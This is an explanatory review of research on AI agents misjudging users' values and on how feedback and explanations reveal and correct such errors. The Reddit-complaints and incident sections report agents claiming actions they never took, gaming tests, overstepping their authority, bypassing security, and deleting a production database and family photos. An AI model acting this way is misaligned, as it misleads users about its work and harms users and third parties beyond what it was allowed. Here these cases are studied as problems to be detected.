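# Detecting and Correcting an Agent's Misrepresentation of Human Values through Feedback

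## What it means for an agent to misrepresent a value

An AI agent is a computer program that takes actions for someone. It may answer letters, book travel, buy things or steer a vehicle, often without asking for approval at each step. Choosing between actions requires a value estimate, which is the agent's picture of what the person considers important and how important. The agent misrepresents the person's values if the estimate behind its actions doesn't match them. Much of value alignment, the branch of AI research that tries to make systems act in accordance with human values, aims to prevent or repair this mismatch.

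*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example of an agent misrepresenting a value. A digital assistant handles a university teacher's correspondence while the teacher is away. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The teacher has turned down such requests before for the sake of consistency, so the assistant sends a polite refusal that cites the rules. But the teacher would have said yes, because in an emergency this severe, care for the student outweighs the rule. The assistant had the facts and the precedents but misjudged how the teacher would weigh consistency against care.

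Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to another city. The agent proposes an overnight train because it is cheap. The user deletes the proposal and books a more expensive day train. The agent was probably wrong about something to do with this user, but it is hard to tell what.

### Values, goals and preferences

A value is something a person or group considers important in life, such as safety, privacy or thrift. Most alignment researchers who define the word borrow from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs tied to emotion that refer to desirable goals, serve as standards for judgment, and apply beyond any particular action or situation. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) illustrates the last feature with honesty, which may matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. People also rank their values.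 Few people oppose thrift or comfort, and much of the difference between two people lies in how they rank such values.

A preference is narrower than a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a subjective comparison of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". Wanting the day train more than the night train is a preference, while thrift is a value that applies to groceries and heating bills as well as trains. Someone can care a great deal about thrift and still pay more for the day train.

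In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a survey of 172 papers, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) describe goals as what values turn into in a given context, such as arriving by Friday noon, rested and without overspending. They warn that the values behind a goal are not necessarily obvious from the goal, which matters for any agent trying to infer values from goals.

Researchers often ignore these distinctions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 value-alignment papers in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, and found that 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a substitute for them, figures that Hegemann and colleagues cite. How the reviewers chose the papers explains part of this result. They started with four much-cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 in which values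 were a central concern. All four starting papers come from research on training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, so preferences were likely to come up in the papers that cite them.

The counts are also less reliable than the percentages suggest. Two readers judged each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether it defines value. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.22. The 82% figure is somewhat more reliable (85.5% agreement, kappa 0.47). The finding that 53% of papers treat values as static deserves little weight, since readers agreed on that question about half the time. It is safer to read the 79% only as "a large majority". McKinlay and colleagues, who drew their papers from a database search rather than from those four starting points, also found that authors use "values", "goals" and "preferences"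 interchangeably.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think this looseness does harm. They call the dominant practice "preferentist" and say it assumes that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality amounts to maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that AI systems should follow the preferences of one or more people. One of their objections is that the usual mathematical theory of rational choice does not specify which preferences are acceptable. They would align a system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant.

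A practical defence of using preferences is that people find them easier to express than values or goals. Hegemann and colleagues accept preference judgements as evidence about values but deny that the two are interchangeable, which is the more useful position for understanding corrections. If preferences were values, the agent would learn from the user's deletion only that the user prefers day trains to night trains, and could infer nothing about the hotel.

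### One correction, several readings

The user paid more to avoid the night train, and at least half a dozen explanations fit. Sleep may matter more to this user, relative to thrift, than the agent estimated. The user may feel unsafe in a shared compartment, and the agent's estimate may leave out safety altogether. The user may want to see the mountains. An employer may be paying, in which case the user values thrift as much as ever but it doesn't apply to this trip. The agent may have estimated the user's values correctly but misread a timetable, or it may lack the common sense to recognize that a four o'clock arrival is a nuisance. The user may also have pressed the wrong button.

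The correction, one train in place of another, is the same under each of these readings, but each calls for different behaviour next time. If the reason was sleep, the agent should look for a quiet hotel. If it was safety, the cheapest day bus might be acceptable. If it was that the employer paid, the agent should put the night train back at the top of the list for the summer holiday.

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that people's rankings of values are often implicit in what they do, even to themselves, so a record of their actions may not show those rankings. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from observed behaviour to the scoring rule that would explain it. Critics of the method, whom Liscio and colleagues cite, point out that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both what a person wants and how rationally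 they pursue it, because someone with unusual wants and someone who chooses carelessly can act in the same way.

Asking people directly about their values is of limited help because questionnaires often draw incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't match real behaviour. Liscio and colleagues therefore want agents to collect both people's actions and the reasons they give for them. McKinlay and colleagues describe one test of this idea, in which Siebert and colleagues (2022) used a survey of choices and stated motivations to estimate how people rank their values. Using both worked slightly better than using the motivations alone, so the motivations provided most of the usable information in that survey. However, McKinlay and colleagues caution that the values that drive a choice may differ from the ones people mention when asked to justify it.

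### Where the estimate sits

What a correction can change depends on the form the estimate takes. The mathematical form is a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. Often it is a weighted sum of features, meaning measurable aspects of the outcome:

score of a trip = w₁ × cost + w₂ × travel time + w₃ × comfort

The weights (the w's) express how much each feature counts, and those on cost and travel time would normally be negative. Only the weight on cost represents thrift in this rule. If the user's real concern is safety at night, safety is a missing value: the rule has no feature for it, so no setting of the weights can express it.

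An agent's estimate of a user's values can also be written in words. Hegemann and colleagues note that interactive systems now build persistent models of their users, and an agent based on a language model might keep a note such as "prefers cheap travel" and consult it before each booking. A user can read and edit such a note more easily than a list of weights. But the note doesn't specify how cheap, who is paying, or how much sleep the user would give up to save money. The language model has to fill these gaps each time, so it may misinterpret a note that is accurate.

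The least visible form consists of dispositions that a model acquires in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and training then adjusts the language model's parameters to favour outputs that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and learns from the pairs themselves. Both methods spread the result across the model's parameters, so there is no single line that a user could find and correct. The result also reflects the preferences of the people who made the comparisons. Smart and colleagues quote one of their four starting papers, which admits that its procedure aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

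One agent can combine all of these. A trip-booking agent might have a trained tendency to suggest cheaper options, a memory file that says the user likes comfort, and a search tool that sorts by price. If the user edits the memory file and the agent still suggests the night train, the fault may lie in the sorting rule or in the training.

### Errors and misreports

Besides estimating a user's values wrongly, an agent can misreport, which means making a false statement about its actions, its reasons or its value estimate. Suppose the agent gives price far too much weight and, when the user asks, replies that it put price first. That report is accurate, so the user knows what to fix. If the agent never searched for day trains but tells the user that none run on Thursdays, it has misreported, though its estimate of the user's values may be good. The worst case is an agent that overweights price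 and says it chose the night train for comfort, because a user who believes this explanation will correct the wrong thing.

A misreport doesn't require an intention to deceive. Hegemann and colleagues cite ValueActionLens, a 2025 test by Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanu Mitra, which found discrepancies between the values that language models state and the options they select. A gap of that kind makes a model's account of its own values weak evidence about how it will act, whatever the cause of the gap. (Liscio and colleagues use "misreport" for something else, namely people who give their agents false information about themselves.)

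An agent may also estimate a person's values correctly but fail to act on them. Hegemann and colleagues, whose scale measures how well aligned a system seems to its users, distinguish value understanding (whether the system appears to grasp what matters to the user) from value manifestation (whether its actions reflect it). An agent whose memory correctly records a dislike of night trains will still book one if the alternatives cost more than it is allowed to spend. Changing the memory in response would make things worse, because the record is already correct.

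### Three steps, and an error at each

Liscio and colleagues divide value inference, the process of estimating values from behaviour, into identification, estimation and aggregation. Identification means finding which values are relevant in the situation, estimation means working out how each person ranks them, and aggregation means combining many people's rankings into one.

Their example is a public consultation on COVID-19 rules, held on an online platform where citizens, healthcare providers and small businesses discuss proposals and vote. The system infers a ranking of values for a participant called Amber that differs noticeably from the one it infers for society as a whole, and Amber's agent investigates why. The list of values may leave out something Amber cares about, which is a failure of identification. The system may have misinterpreted what she did on the platform, which is a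 failure of estimation. Amber may dispute that she differs from society at all, which calls the aggregation into question. Or nothing may be wrong, and Amber disagrees with most people. To find out, the agent can ask her, for example, why she voted for a particular proposal, and show her which values the system found in her arguments.

The scheme is a proposal and Amber is fictional, so it provides no evidence that such an agent would find the right fault. But it distinguishes the possible interpretations of the train correction well. An estimate that omits safety has an identification error, while one that includes thrift and sleep but ranks them wrongly for this user has an estimation error. Context complicates both steps because people don't rank values the same way in every situation. In Liscio and colleagues' example, someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order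 during a pandemic. Similarly, an agent that learned about thrift from a user's holidays may be wrong about the same user's business trips.

Aggregation errors arise only when the agent acts for more than one person. Suppose four friends travel together, and three care most about saving money while the fourth cares most about sleep. A utilitarian rule, as Liscio and colleagues use the term, picks the consensus closest to the majority, so the agent books the night train. An egalitarian rule minimises the distance to whoever ends up furthest from the consensus, so the fourth friend's sleep counts for more. Under either rule, the agent may have understood all four people correctly, and someone may still complain that it got their values wrong. That complaint is about how the agent combined the values, so changing its understanding of the fourth friend wouldn't resolve it.

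A single consensus can also fail to represent anybody when people fall into separate clusters and the compromise lands between them. And under the egalitarian rule, one person who misstates their values can shift the result significantly.

The difference between one user's values and a group's is easy to miss in the research. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers they reviewed didn't name a specific group whose values a system should follow. McKinlay and colleagues found that most papers covered only alignment between two agents, typically one person and one machine.

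### Why one specification is not enough

McKinlay and colleagues conclude from their survey that values are hard to state and change over time, and they define value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". A designer therefore can't write values down once and be done. People struggle to put their values into words outside concrete examples, and designers can't foresee every situation an agent will meet. For example, a self-driving car should drive safely and smoothly, but that requirement is hard to translate into a reward function. Some mismatch between the agent's values and people's values is therefore likely from the start.

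More misrepresentation arises later, as values or their relative weights change at different speeds. A care robot may need to weigh values differently for a patient and for a visiting relative, and may have to adjust in the time it takes to move between two rooms. A social media user who wanted entertainment may decide over several months to protect their mental health, and a recommender built around the earlier wish no longer suits them. Whole societies change what a value requires over centuries, as happened with honour and duelling.

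McKinlay and colleagues therefore divide the process into two parts. The first identifies values and applies them in a given context. The second, which they call calibration, consists of evaluation, feedback and adjustment. Designers may return to the first part if calibration reveals a neglected value or a person nobody had consulted. An agent that treats the user's change of train as information about the user is doing calibration on a small scale.

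Their survey is limited because a single person did the coding and the literature search stops in November 2023, before most of the work on language-model agents that book trips and answer mail. Up to that date, at least, researchers had neglected calibration. They had not settled how often an agent should check its estimate against the person, and every check takes some of the person's attention and reduces their privacy somewhat.

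## What people notice when an agent gets a value wrong

Somebody has to notice a mistake before anyone can correct it. The user with the night train noticed straight away because the agent proposed the train before booking it and the user read the proposal. If the agent had bought the ticket without asking and filed the confirmation, the user might not have noticed until they got to the station.

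People notice an agent's behaviour rather than how it weighs values such as thrift and sleep. They see it do something surprising, fail at a task, write something that makes them uncomfortable, or break a rule of ordinary manners. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes two such cases in a collection of incidents. In one, a journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites for people, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card. In the other, ChatGPT began addressing users by first names they had never given it, even users who had switched off its memory.

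The purchase and the first name are easy to notice, but, as with the night train, it is harder to say which value is at stake. The journalist might mind the $31 or mind not being asked. Either event can annoy someone who never works out which value is at stake, and a refund may well end the annoyance over the eggs.

### From the event to the value

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) tried to trace how people get from a misaligned response to the value at stake. They recruited 12 researchers, in fields from machine learning to the humanities, who used large language models as research assistants. For two weeks the participants kept a "misalignment diary", a digital form with four parts: what they had asked for and why, where the response departed from what they expected, what they did about it, and how it ended. They deliberately defined misalignment loosely,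 as any moment when the response didn't fit the situation, including when it merely felt wrong.

The participants then met in four workshops of three people, each lasting about three hours. Everyone presented two diary entries and worked through three questions: what happened, why it mattered, and what was at stake. The organisers intended the last question to identify the value. They explained what they meant by a value but did not provide a list, to avoid suggesting answers.

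One participant asked the model what to do if people in a study became distressed. The model suggested that excluding people in the middle of a mental health crisis would not fit the "lived experience" approach, because it would avoid certain experiences. This was bad advice because following it could hurt someone. The value involved became explicit only later, when the participant's group said it wanted to work with vulnerable people "carefully and responsibly". In terms of a value estimate, the model gave too much weight to completeness and too little to care.

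Most entries were more mundane. Participants recorded invented authors, wrong quotations and dead links. A model described repairs to some code as "bulletproof" when they didn't work. One person spent longer prompting for a figure than it would have taken to draw it. Another asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American ones, though they admitted the request was very broad. A few participants were satisfied with what they got.

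When asked in the workshops what was at stake, participants repeatedly named scientific integrity and reliable research. Some also named values from outside work, such as sustainability, respect and human care, and one group saw that reliability and sustainability can conflict. But Arzberger and colleagues report that values "rarely surfaced explicitly" and became visible through breakdown or discomfort. Participants often struggled to connect an episode to a value even with a definition and a facilitator to help them. Someone using a chatbot alone has neither, and may never identify the value involved. The workshops could also have prompted participants to supply a value for an episode that had only been a nuisance.

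### What people do about it, and why some do nothing

The diarists mostly repaired the output, by asking again for something more concise or by adding examples and articles. One wrote back with "a bit of angry wording", and another opened a new session so that earlier material wouldn't affect the answer. These repairs are sensible, but a request for shorter text gives the model as little information about values as the change of trains did. Arzberger and colleagues also cite a study of people with AI companions, who responded in much the same way by confronting the system, rewording their prompts or giving up.

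Some participants didn't intervene. One knew no tricks for writing prompts and "wasn't really interested to learn". The more technical participants were more willing to troubleshoot, so the corrections a system receives may come disproportionately from people who enjoy troubleshooting. In the workshops, several groups said they would discard output that conflicted with their ethics, or use the model less, and they saw this as a deliberate choice rather than as giving up.

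Silence is hard to interpret for any agent that learns from corrections, because users stop typing both when they give up in disgust and when they have what they needed. An agent that reads silence as approval will become more confident in its estimate of a user's values even when that estimate has just driven the user away.

The study is small, and its authors present it as exploratory. They recruited participants through their own academic networks and looked at a single use of AI, by people whose work is putting things into words. Two authors interpreted the diaries and other written material together without measuring how often they agreed, which is normal for their method. The diaries also record only what participants noticed. The study is therefore decent evidence that breakdowns come first and values come later, but it doesn't show how often agents get values wrong.

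### When researchers do the judging

Reading the conversations afterwards avoids some of these problems, since a reader can flag errors the user overlooked. Motnikar, Baum and colleagues did this in *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) with a career-counselling chatbot that a large European public employment service launched in early 2024. The service had built it on ChatGPT and connected it to databases of jobs and courses. Users soon complained of false information and biased answers.

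The researchers had the logs of 16,908 sessions from February and March 2024. Many visitors were joking or testing the system, so the researchers filtered the logs down to 1,863 conversations that looked more serious. From these they selected 187 in which users had disclosed something sensitive, such as an illness, a disability or money trouble. The chatbot produced 593 outputs in those 187 conversations.

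The team identified nine values that mattered in the chatbot's conversations, and 32 ways in which the chatbot fell short of them. The values were attentivity, helpfulness, coherence, constructiveness, courtesy, prudence, sensitivity, truthfulness and clarity. The chatbot fell short most often on attentivity, which means keeping track of what matters in the conversation, with problems in 153 of the 593 outputs (25.80%). For instance, it repeated itself, and it suggested teaching to someone who had said they no longer wanted to teach. It fell short least often on clarity, with problems in 36 outputs (6.07%).

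Three coders and a lead researcher made these judgements, without input from users. Each coder read a separate share of the conversations. They noted 1,034 problems, then reviewed them together, merging categories, settling disagreements and removing cases they agreed were not problems, which left 585. Even trained readers who were looking for misalignment dropped or merged over two fifths of what they had flagged, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a single flag as an established error.

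The percentages are also dated, because the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5. Several of the nine values describe a good conversation more than things a jobseeker ranks against thrift or security. The errors closest to a wrong value estimate are what Motnikar and colleagues call misattribution, where the chatbot mistook a personal characteristic for an interest. For example, it suggested that an overweight person become a dietologist.

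Users and analysts can also describe the same problem differently. The public complained about bias, especially gender bias. The researchers split this into four parts: recognising when gender is relevant, giving fitting answers, addressing people properly, and staying consistent. The people who complained were right that something was wrong, but each part may need a different repair, so a developer who knew only that they had complained of "bias" would still have had to work out which part to fix.

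In one conversation the user wrote, "You're not serious, are you?" The chatbot missed this clear sign that the user had noticed a problem.

### Failures in delegated work

A chatbot's mistakes appear on the screen, but an agent that works through many steps may show its user only the result. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what users complain about in such work. They counted behaviour as a failure if it departed from the user's expectations of how the job should be done, even if the job succeeded. They left out general complaints and cases where the agent wasn't capable enough.

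The researchers analyzed 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They built an initial list of failure types from 120 posts, used a language model to search for others they had missed, and then had the model classify all the posts. It found 6,623 reports of failure in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted these reports into 23 categories and seven groups.

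| Group | Share of reports | Most common complaint in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent runs on without making progress (15.4%) |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | It ignores an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports actions that it never took (10.3%) |
| Limits of its authority | 15.7% | It does work outside the task (7.5%) |
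| Social norms | 6.8% | It sounds more certain than it should (3.6%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals data to people who shouldn't have them |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It passes the test but misses the point |

These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. Most of the communities are about programming or running one's own models, and people post about what annoys them. On a validation sample of 95 posts, the classifier was nearly always right when it flagged a failure (precision 0.95), but it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

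Almost none of the categories is named after a value, although one can often guess the value behind a complaint. For example, one user complained that an agent sent 50 items to a language model one at a time when a simple lookup would have worked, presumably because that user cares about thrift.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 people with plenty of experience of agents, nearly half of them software engineers. The survey first asked for a time when an agent had failed to meet expectations. Only 36 people described a specific delegation failure, and the answers together covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read scenarios illustrating five of the categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. This time, participants reported experiences in all 23 categories. Of the 16 people who read about an agent that gave excessive flattery or apologies, 13 said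 they had encountered one, though nobody had mentioned this in response to the first question.

The researchers conclude that people need cues to remember failures. This is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because the opening question asked for only one instance, and 36 anecdotes were unlikely to cover all 23 categories. The comparison still suggests that asking "Has the agent done anything you didn't like?" is a poor way to learn about failures, and that presenting a concrete scenario works better.

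Survey respondents also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, the failures they considered more serious tended to be the ones they expected to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders). They rated bypassing a security control as the most serious failure. These are partly ratings of imagined events, and people may find a failure more alarming because it is hidden. But if the ratings are roughly right, the problems users notice are disproportionately the milder ones.

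People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than people who only thought it could happen. This is weak evidence that failures are easy to notice, because people can only report experiencing the ones they noticed. Only one person in 14 had known an agent to expose information, and five in 17 had known one to bypass security. These figures may be too low for the same reason, since both failures can easily happen without the user seeing them.

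### Why people see less as agents do more

Wang and colleagues studied public incidents instead of complaints. They sorted 695 cases from two open collections of AI failures, covering 2016 to 2026, into 12 types of breakdown between agents and people. In 453 cases the system had low autonomy, meaning a person took part in each contribution it made. In the other 242 the agent took the lead and the person only delegated, approved or watched.

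The most common type of incident, with 261 cases, was an agent going beyond what its user thought they had authorised. The next most common were information of unclear origin (224) and errors that nobody noticed before they affected later actions or other people (152). One incident can belong to several types. All 12 types occurred at both levels of autonomy but took different forms at each.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how often a person is involved. In a chat, the person can check every reply. Someone who delegates a whole job checks at the start and the end, and the agent may do dozens of things in between. If the agent plans an entire trip, the itinerary will show the night train but not the quiet hotel the agent rejected to save eight euros.

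The agent can also change things during that interval. Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork was tidying a desktop when a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. The user couldn't see which files the agent was removing. Errors can spread, too. An agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let in everyone else. More than 170 applications were released with the flaw before anyone caught it.

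At the end of a task, the user often sees the agent's own summary, which makes the misreports in the Reddit study especially troublesome. If the agent falsely says it updated the files, only someone who opens them will find out. One surveyed user made a habit of reviewing every change before accepting it "rather than trusting the agent's summary".

Sometimes someone other than the user is best placed to notice the mistake. While testing what it could do with a gym's booking system, one agent removed another member from a waiting list and then couldn't restore their place. This was plainly unfair, but monitoring the user's satisfaction would have missed it because the user lost nothing, and the member who lost the place had no way to give the agent feedback.

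People also stop checking when things go well. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes of his fatal trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes. Similarly, after a travel agent makes twenty good bookings in a row, most people will skim the twenty-first.

In 60 incidents, people could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved agents operating with high autonomy. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

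The mechanism and individual incidents make a good argument that autonomy reduces visibility, but the counts don't prove it. Users couldn't tell what the agent was doing in 19 incidents at each level of autonomy, which is about 4% of the low-autonomy incidents and 8% of the high-autonomy ones. Errors that went unnoticed at first were more common at low autonomy, making up about 25% of incidents compared with 16% at high autonomy. Both comparisons are weak evidence because an incident enters a public collection only after somebody discovers it, so failures that stayed hidden are missing at both levels. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly recent, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about prevalence. Reduced visibility can also make feedback misleading, since people may approve of work whose faults they can't see.

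Keeping a person involved at every step isn't a complete remedy either. People can start approving steps out of habit, and low-autonomy systems also produced many undetected errors. Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, all visible in the text. An academic outside the firm spotted the errors after publication.

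### Signs that a value may be wrong

The signs below come from these cases and complaints. None of the four studies tested them as a checklist, and the false alarms are mostly inferred, so each sign is a reason to look more closely before changing the agent's estimate.

- The agent does something nobody asked for. It may have overstepped, but some unrequested steps are necessary, as when repairing one file means changing another. The user may also have given permission earlier and forgotten.
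- The user has to make the same correction again. This can mean that the agent gives the value too little weight. It can also mean that the agent lost track of the earlier message, which was the commonest kind of trouble in the career-counselling logs.
- The tone grates. An agent that jokes about someone's illness may have misjudged what matters to them. One that addresses a teenager as "Dear Sir" has probably only misjudged the register.
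- The results keep leaning the same way, for example towards the cheapest option or towards American sources. Before blaming the agent's priorities, it is worth checking whether the request was too broad, or whether nothing else was available.
- The job takes far more time or money than it seemed to deserve. The agent may care too little about thrift. But the task may be harder than it looked, and an agent that seems stuck may be waiting for a slow website.
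- The agent takes a serious step without asking. This is alarming unless the user had told it to go ahead. Agents that ask too often annoy people as well, and Reddit users complained about that too.
- The agent's account doesn't match the files or the bank statement. This is good evidence of a misreport, which is a separate fault from a wrong estimate, though a payment may simply not have cleared yet.
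- The user quietly redoes the work or stops using the agent. Dissatisfaction is one explanation. Another is that the user no longer needs the job done, or likes doing it.
- Somebody else complains. The agent may have ignored a person whose interests the user would have wanted it to respect. It may also have faithfully carried out a decision that the other person dislikes, in which case the complaint is really about the user.

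## Getting the agent to show what it thinks a person values

A user who suspects that an agent has misjudged one of their values needs to see the agent's estimate of it, preferably before the agent acts on it again. Stating their wishes more clearly isn't enough, because the agent can misunderstand the clearer version too. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists verification as one of twelve problems for people who build agents. It argues that users should be able to check whether they understand the agent's plans and whether the agent understands their goals, preferences and feedback.

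In one of their examples, a user asks for a business trip and specifies the destination, preferred airlines and meeting times. The agent instead plans a holiday with scenic flights, guided tours and a luxury resort far from the meetings. If the agent had written "I assume you want to enjoy the area" before booking anything, the user could have corrected that assumption in a few seconds.

Bansal and colleagues based their list on experience and earlier research and didn't test any remedies. An agent could show what it thinks a person values by giving a reason for each proposal, stating the trade-offs it is making, displaying a profile of the person's values, or predicting what the person would choose.

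### Reasons and trade-offs

If the agent labels the night train "cheapest option", the user learns that the agent chose it for its price. A reason can also prevent a needless correction. Bansal and colleagues imagine a shopping agent that buys a part that looks overpriced because the cheaper model is incompatible with what the user needs. Without the reason, the user could easily conclude that the agent gives too little weight to saving money.

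When an agent gives a reason for a proposal, it usually mentions only what favors the proposal. If the reason is "cheapest option", the user can't tell whether the agent gave sleep a low weight or never considered it. A statement of the trade-off is more useful, for example "This saves 60 euros, but you won't sleep in a proper bed that night". The user can then object to how the agent weighs money against sleep. But if the agent's estimate of the user's values leaves out safety, the agent won't mention it, and a comparison of price and sleep may look more complete than it is.

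Longer statements also take longer to read and answer. Bansal and colleagues describe an email agent that asks about tone, length and recipients every time, even though the user has answered before. They propose that it ask only when a request is new or ambiguous. This is sensible, but an agent that is wrong about what the user values may not recognize that a request is ambiguous.

### The Scout Exploration Game

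Yuan, Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation in a browser game (*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, 2022). One person commands three simulated robot scouts that must find a safe path across an unknown 20-by-20-tile map. Along the way, the scouts can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. Each goal has a weight, and the weights sum to 1.

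Only the human knows the weights. The researchers used seven sets of them. Four had one dominant goal, two had two equally important goals, and one gave weight to everything except resources. The human can't steer the scouts, only accept or reject the route each one proposes in each round. The scouts then revise their estimate of the weights with a rule that treats the human as a cooperative teacher. If the human rejects a scout's route, the scout can't propose another in that round, so it has to act on its revised estimate. Games averaged about 18 rounds of feedback.

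The scouts always proposed the routes that scored best under their current estimate. They might have learned faster by proposing the routes that would produce the most informative answers. However, Yuan and colleagues reasoned that the scouts would tend to be least certain about those routes, so proposing them would make the scouts look unreliable and obscure their estimate.

The researchers randomly assigned 135 participants to three groups of 45. The first group saw only the proposed routes. The second also saw a brief explanation, for instance that a route was among the top 1% for saving time. The third saw the trade-offs as well, for instance that the scout's proposal favored saving time at the expense of exploration and resources, and how the scouts' estimated weights were changing. The scouts planned and learned in the same way in all three groups.

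Yuan and colleagues made two measurements, both with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Four goals form six pairs, and if there are no ties:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1 and unrelated ones score about 0. One measurement compared the scout robots' estimated weights with the true weights, to measure how well the scouts had learned the human's priorities. The other compared the scouts' estimate with what participants thought it was, to measure how well participants understood what the scouts had learned. Participants periodically gave their answers by setting four sliders. The scouts never used these settings.

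The scouts reached a tau of about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, they ordered about 3.6, 4.2 and 4.5 of the six pairs correctly, compared with three for guessing. The scouts that explained themselves were ahead by a quarter of the way through the game and stayed ahead. Brief and full explanations didn't differ significantly. All the scouts learned the same way, so the gain most likely came from people giving more informative answers when they knew why a scout had proposed a route.

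Participants who saw no explanations read the scouts' estimate no better at the end of the game than at the beginning, even though they had watched the scouts throughout. Both groups that saw explanations improved. From the halfway point, participants who saw full explanations read the estimate more accurately than either of the other groups. Those who saw brief explanations did better than those who saw none only at the end of the game.

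The added detail therefore helped people understand the robots but didn't significantly help the robots learn. Yuan and colleagues suggest that participants may have had too much else to attend to, or that the feedback was too coarse. Three proposals allow only eight combinations of yes and no, so someone who understands the robots perfectly will often give the same answer as someone who half understands them. If coarse feedback is the reason, full explanations might be more useful to an agent that accepts corrections in sentences, but this experiment can't show that.

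Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a disastrous mistake, so participants had little reason to distrust them. Trust ratings would have been a poor measure of whether participants understood the scouts.

The game was easier than real use in several ways. The researchers assigned the values, and participants could look them up on the screen at any time. A traveller has no such display and may be unsure how much a night's sleep is worth. The list of goals was fixed and known to both sides, so nobody could object that the scouts had overlooked a fifth goal. The scouts' explanations came from templates that the system filled in from its actual estimate, so they could be incomplete but couldn't describe priorities the scouts didn't have. Language models write their explanations freely, so those explanations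 can describe priorities the model doesn't have.

### Profiles that people can read and edit

An agent can also show its whole picture of the user at once. When Bansal and colleagues wrote, ChatGPT displayed a list of facts it had stored about a user and let the user delete them. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) notes that a written profile also lets users spot outdated entries.

The profile still has to be accurate. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people in their twenties to chat for several weeks with "Day", a companion built on the language model Claude Sonnet 4. Day was instructed to be a curious friend, with no mention of values. Participants also filled in a 57-item questionnaire covering the 19 values in Schwartz's theory. A language model then answered the same questionnaire on each person's behalf, using only the chats, and participants reviewed its answers and reasons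 in an interview.

On average, the model matched the participant's rating exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. Two ratings picked at random would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. This suggests the model had learned something about these people, but not much.

Predictions can also be close for most people without distinguishing between them. On the freedom to develop one's own ideas, the model came within one point about 75% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was almost zero (0.01). Probably most participants rated this value highly and the model gave a high rating for nearly everyone. On the importance of wealth, it came within one point only 49% of the time and gave inconsistent answers to the three relevant items.

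Participants compared a chart of their own questionnaire answers with a chart of the model's, without knowing which was which, and 15 of the 20 preferred their own. They were more generous about a map of the topics they had discussed, agreeing on average that it represented their values accurately (3.95 out of 5), because a plausible overview is easier to approve than a specific rating.

Participants found several kinds of error in the ratings. One man had never mentioned national security, so the model rated its importance to him as 2 out of 6, while he had given it 5. Another had mentioned a cheap kebab, which the model cited as evidence that he didn't care about wealth. He called this "super forced". A third liked to provoke reactions from the chatbot out of curiosity, which the model interpreted as a desire for power over people. The model also interpreted one woman's shyness as a strong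 concern about being shamed by others, though she said she didn't much care what other people thought. Participants could diagnose these errors only because they could see the model's reasons as well as its ratings.

Some disagreements came from how participants answered the questionnaire. Two realised they had misread questions, and a Korean participant said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of the scale. The questionnaire is therefore only an approximate standard for judging the model.

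Profiles also go wrong when they generalise from one situation or keep information that no longer applies. A user of AI companions in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) complained that the AI always treated them as "introverted", although they were sometimes outgoing. Another often confided in the AI, which inferred that they wanted a listener rather than advice. Information about a cold also remained active weeks later. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) notes that deployed memory systems tend to keep old entries, so a wrong guess may remain until the user deletes it.

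Users can delete what an agent has stored about them only if they know it is there. According to *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some users didn't know that tools for managing memory existed, and users had no defence against things the system had inferred without being told. Research on advertising profiles, reviewed in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), found that people were often surprised by what companies had inferred about them, and that some edited their profiles when they could see them.

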